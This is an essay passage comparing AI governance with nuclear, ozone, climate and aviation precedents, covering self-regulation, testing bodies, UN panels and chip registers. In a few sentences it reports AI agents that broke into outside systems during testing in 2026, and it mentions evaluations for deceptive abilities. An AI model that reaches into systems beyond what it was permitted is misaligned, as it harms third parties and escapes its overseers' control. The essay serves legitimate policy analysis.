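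A busy organisation may still achieve little. The climate convention's members meet every year, yet emissions remain far above their 1990 level. A moratorium can also hold without any organisation to enforce it, as the biologists' moratorium of 1974 did.

Judging an institution's effect means estimating what would have happened without it, and the evidence is seldom as good as it is for ozone. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Air samples from South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China as a major source. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions had dropped sharply by 2019. The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors of its own, but outsiders could detect the violations, identify a likely source and confirm that emissions fell. The effect of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is much harder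 to separate from that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The features that keep an institution alive can also limit what it achieves. INPO's secrecy encourages frankness but also makes it easier for a company to put off repairs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably not exist if it had required the five nuclear powers to disarm by a particular date. Because it set no date, they have been able to postpone disarmament for more than half a century.

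### What the six cases can't settle

Several of these explanations overlap. Companies and governments are unlikely to block a rule that helps them or requires nothing of them, so private interest and a modest function often only explain why nobody objected. A prepared plan and a rich host are more distinct, because they affect how quickly supporters can act once objections are resolved. But a host that funds an institution can usually close it, so it is also one of the parties that can object.

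Six cases are too few to measure how much each explanation matters. The IPCC had a plan, hosts, a modest function and support from governments that had reasons to want it, while the Toronto target had none of these. Nearly every explanation fits both outcomes, so comparing the two can't show which explanation is right.

The choice of pairs has a similar effect. In most pairs, the successful demand asked for less than the failed one, so modest demands were bound to look effective. The atomic pair is a partial exception, because the civilian commission was very powerful and owned every plant that could make bomb material. The arms race pair is another, because the freeze would only have stopped new weapons, while the INF Treaty destroyed existing ones.

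Even a long case may provide only one piece of evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the history of international control from 1944 to 1951 as, to some extent, a single observation, because one large shock to the decisions could have changed the outcome. They suggest relying less on the outcome and more on how officials formed their beliefs and responded to new information. The same advice applies to the freeze, whose prospects would have looked different if Gorbachev had come to power three years earlier.

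Studying mainly the survivors adds to the problem. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni points out that scholars have written much about why NATO outlived the Cold War but have seldom compared it with alliances that dissolved once the threat had passed. A feature that NATO shares with those alliances cannot explain why NATO lasted. The failed demands in the table partly correct for this, but they all come from famous alarms.

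Some causes may fall outside the six explanations. Vermeer, who compared nuclear technology, genetic engineering, encryption and the internet, emphasises whether a technology depends on physical assets that someone can monitor and control. Uranium enrichment plants and CFC factories are hard to move and fairly hard to hide for long. That could explain some of the success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, whatever their members wanted.

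## How far the earlier cases apply to AI

People who look for a precedent for AI usually choose nuclear weapons, partly because the nuclear age left so many institutions to copy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for articles, preprints and reports in English, then followed up their references. Each work had to be mainly about AI's risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history or theory. She excluded works that did not examine a nuclear case closely enough or made no recommendations for AI. Her selection therefore favours people who had already found the history useful, and the review cannot be used to estimate how many researchers think the comparison worthless.

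The works deal with four areas.

- On the first years of the bomb, Toby Ord documented how Soviet spies got past the security at Los Alamos. He concluded that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they reach powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind.
- On rivalry between great powers, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the idea of nuclear deterrence. A country that tried to dominate the others with AI would have to expect them to sabotage its AI infrastructure.
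- On international bodies and treaties, researchers often discuss the IAEA as a model, though most of them also stress its limits.
- On safety rules within one country, researchers borrow from the regulation of nuclear power stations. Some would make developers prove that a risk is below a set limit. Hatz found this group fairly optimistic.

Her main conclusion is that nuclear history can be useful even where AI differs from it. It gives researchers terms such as deterrence, examples of failed plans, and a reason to discuss ambitious proposals, since governments once seriously considered putting the world's uranium under one authority. She also noticed that early studies often focused on the 1940s, and later ones on the IAEA and arms treaties. AI may be changing faster than researchers can decide which period to compare it with.

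### Which differences still hold

In March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT, Zaidi and Dafoe listed the main differences between AI and nuclear technology. One was that companies led the development of AI, whereas governments had controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its early decades. Companies still lead AI development. The Genesis Mission is an American plan to combine government resources with those of technology companies. A commentator in the South China Morning Post objected to comparing it with the Manhattan Project because Washington had gone from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant". The government does not own the technology, but it can still intervene, as it did in June 2026 when its order led Anthropic to switch off two models.

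The contrast in secrecy between AI and the atomic bomb has weakened since 2021, when AI seemed much more public than the bomb had been. Outside testers now see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and under a non-disclosure agreement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Some companies still publish their model weights, so AI remains far more open than the Manhattan Project was.

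Zaidi and Dafoe also expected the danger from AI accidents to be harder to see. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 made it more visible, and supported another item on the list, that accidents are harder to prevent in systems that adapt. But a break-in is far less severe than the destruction of a city. In *Of course the government should regulate AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Michael Hiltzik argues that regulation almost always comes well after the harm. Doctors had identified black lung in coal miners by the mid-nineteenth century, but federal oversight of coal dust began only in 1969. The recombinant DNA rules are an exception, since scientists wrote them before any known harm. If AI follows the pattern Hiltzik describes, the break-ins may not have been bad enough to produce binding rules.

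Verification is not much easier than it was in 2021. A nuclear test shakes the ground, whereas a training run looks from outside much like any other work in a data centre. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, thought the problem might be manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips. He expected governments to accept only less costly checks than they had for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a low priority, but he thought this could change. It probably has begun to, since the leaders' call of September 2026 included verification, though neither the United States nor China signed it.

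Recent events have strengthened the argument about strategic value. Once a country can strike back after any nuclear attack, extra warheads add little, and Zaidi and Dafoe saw no similar plateau for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* similarly argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the value of AI rises continuously. By 2026 Amodei was worried about models that could rapidly improve themselves, which would make a small lead worth even more. This matters for treaties because, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were each vulnerable to the other. They see no comparable understanding about AI yet.

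### An INPO for AI

David Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, argued in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that AI companies should create their own version of the nuclear industry's inspectorate. A month later, in the Live Science article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj called the largest AI companies "hostages of one another", much as Rees had described the nuclear companies.

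Like nuclear companies, AI companies fear each other's accidents, which gives them a reason to cooperate. But they also fear falling behind, which gives them a reason to race and weakens the comparison. Bhardwaj writes that if one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. A nuclear company had no such reason to copy a careless one.

| What helped INPO | American nuclear power | AI in late 2026 |
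|---|---|---|
| Shared fear | One bad accident could turn the public against every plant | Companies share bad publicity, but may win customers from a rival in trouble |
| Little competition | Local monopolies | Rivals for the same customers, engineers and investors |
| Full membership | Every company with a plant joined | A few companies could cover most of the frontier |
| Borrowed experts | Plants lent staff to inspect each other | Companies fear losing key staff and trade secrets |
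| A regulator behind it | The NRC could close a plant | No American agency licenses models |
| A common insurer | Poor ratings affected premiums | No equivalent |

Victor knows about most of these obstacles. He thinks enough top engineers care about safety to staff a review body if it pays them well, and he would start with the big companies working in the United States. He doubts that the incidents so far are serious enough to get such a body started, but he warns that waiting will make it harder to set one up, because more companies will reach the frontier, in China and elsewhere.

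Even supporters of self-regulation see competition as a serious obstacle. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation*, which recommends self-regulation, describes the AI industry as "wired for competition, not collaboration". It also quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who points out that companies regulate themselves partly to keep the government out. They have that motive only if they expect the government to act, and Victor thinks the government can no longer make that threat credible. June's order to Anthropic suggests he exaggerates. Still, a company can prepare much more easily for an inspector with published rules than for a sudden order.

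Several writers at the Brookings Institution, where Victor is also a fellow, do not want to rely on AI companies to regulate themselves. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that someone must ensure that these companies make decisions in the public interest. Wheeler's *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* objects that the White House accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) calls for legislation that also gives a voice to people affected by AI.

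An older Brookings essay points to digital platforms, which spent twenty years asking governments to leave them alone while they invaded people's privacy and spread lies. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, makes the same argument about Meta in *Slippery slop*. She writes that its attempts at self-governance seemed mostly intended to head off government scrutiny, and that trials have since revealed that the company hid evidence of harm to children.

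The platforms had no equivalent of the NRC, so their record is good evidence against self-regulation on its own but weaker evidence against an INPO-style body backed by a regulator. Khan and Victor both cite nuclear power as a success, Khan for government regulation and Victor for self-regulation. The American nuclear record doesn't show how much each contributed, so it gives little support for relying on only one.

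### A body modelled on the stockbrokers' regulator

The standards body that Hassabis proposed, modeled on FINRA, could eventually have more power than INPO. Companies would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States.

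The article, two of whose three writers held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and NIST, describes problems that an AI testing body would have and FINRA does not. A test of an AI model might reveal a new way to attack a power grid, whereas examining a stockbroker has never produced information that was itself a national security asset. The body would also be a target for spies because it would have early access to every leading model. Its testers would have no settled science to rely on, while stockbrokers' examiners apply established rules, and a model may change after it passes.

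Funding is another difficulty. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings were far too generous. FINRA tries to avoid such conflicts of interest by having more public governors than industry ones. Under one proposal for AI, companies could pay for shared testing equipment but could not fund whoever defines "safe". Money for that work would presumably have to come from governments or foundations, and the American government spends little on its own AI testing centre.

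Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside each company, which could start sooner. But Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, asks who would select them. If the company selects them, the evaluators are in much the same position as the bond raters.

### Whether the UN panel can do what the IPCC did

Climate change is in some ways a better comparison than the bomb. An energy researcher writing in the magazine Resources points out that AI and climate change both pose global risks, could do irreversible damage, and could lead to a catastrophe, though nobody knows how likely that is. The main difference is that the greatest climate risks lie decades or centuries away, while some AI experts fear a catastrophe within several years.

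The UN's scientific panel on AI is designed to report every year, whereas an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the two panels in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argues that scientists need freedom from political influence, but that governments may find the scientists' work irrelevant if they have no part in it.

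The IPCC divides control between governments and scientists, but the AI panel has no such arrangement. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give the panel guidance, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones. Governments also failed to agree on how the panel should set its procedures. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member governments decides such matters, including rules on conflicts of interest.

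The panel will probably manage the science more easily than the politics, because governments cannot delay its reports but can ignore them. Companies also hold much of the evidence about the most advanced AI and decide who may test it, a problem that climate scientists mostly avoided because anyone with a thermometer can measure the weather.

### What an AI inspector would count

IAEA inspectors count fuel rods and weigh containers, and inspectors of AI would probably count chips, because chips are physical objects and few companies make the most advanced ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register of advanced chips, with checks on who buys them and where they go. One author comes from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. The register would let inspectors estimate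 how large a model someone could train, and a treaty could forbid training runs above a certain number of operations.

Inspecting AI chips would bring back the problem that made the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants reject inspection in 1946, because the same chips can recommend films or train a dangerous model. To find out which, inspectors would need to see what the chips were doing. Governments would have more reason to keep foreign inspectors out of data centres than out of nuclear plants, because a data centre may serve banks, hospitals and soldiers, while a nuclear plant contains few secrets about the rest of a country's economy or army.

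A fixed limit would also go out of date. Suppose that better training methods halve the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability every year. A model that needs 8 × 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁶ in three years, so a limit of 10²⁶ would no longer stop anyone from training it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly revise the limit, using tests of what models can do. This is sensible, but it depends on tests that AI scientists have not yet agreed on.

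Copying is harder to control. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but when someone copies a model's weights, the original file remains and the chip register doesn't change. Many companies also want their models to spread because that is how they make money. Chip inspectors might help enforce a pause by detecting a large secret training run, but they could do little to keep an existing model from spreading.

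### Whether aviation is closer

Nuclear technology began as a state secret, whereas companies sell AI to the public, as airlines sell tickets. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the next best comparison after the bomb may be the proposals between 1920 and 1945 for international control of aviation. Governments instead agreed at a conference in Chicago in 1944 to found a more modest body, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which began work in 1947.

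The Chicago delegates could not agree on who should fly which routes. Britain wanted an international authority to allocate them and the United States wanted open competition, so the delegates left the question to deals between pairs of countries. They did agree on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. ICAO still sets technical standards, and national regulators enforce them. A similar body for AI could set common tests and a common way to report accidents, even if governments still disagreed about chip exports.

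ICAO has succeeded in large part because a foreign airliner needs permission to land. A country can turn away an aircraft that falls short of the standards, so an airline that wants to fly abroad has to meet them. But people can use a foreign chatbot over the internet or download a model without permission. Governments with large markets could create a similar condition by making companies meet a standard before they sell there, as Macron has suggested and the EU partly does.

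Aviation is the closer model for AI products already on sale, because they too are in daily commercial use, but it is less useful for the risks that caused the alarm of 2026. Regulators know from long experience how aircraft fail, but nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI. An aircraft also has to pass its tests before it carries passengers, whereas the AI agents of 2026 reached strangers' computers during testing. And ICAO was never meant to slow the development of aircraft or stop countries from building bombers.

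Amodei has asked for binding regulation like that of cars, aircraft and drugs, modeled on national agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). This would go further than copying ICAO, because the FAA can ground a plane and ICAO cannot.

### Whether nuclear analogies mislead

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons instead wants policymakers to give the government time to deal with the dangers. The history of the Manhattan Project is also poor support for racing. Its scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but the German programme never got far.

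Gibbons does find the analogy helpful in one respect, since both technologies can give one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly consequential decision to release a model. But a president's order would kill people directly, while a released model does harm later, through people who misuse it. No government has ever put nuclear weapons on public sale, so nuclear history offers little guidance on releasing a model.

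A year before Gibbons wrote, Hatz answered the general complaint that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare. She argues that if a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, we can learn from finding out why. She and Gibbons are partly talking about different people. Gibbons worries about officials who treat the Manhattan Project as something to repeat, while Hatz defends researchers who study what went wrong as well as what worked.

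Hatz's defence can be stretched too far, because if both similarities and differences make an analogy useful, nothing could count against it. A better test is whether people would have missed the lesson without the history. People can see that software is easy to copy without studying plutonium. Without the example of 1946, they are much more likely to overlook that an agreement can promise both sides the same result and still leave one of them exposed halfway through.
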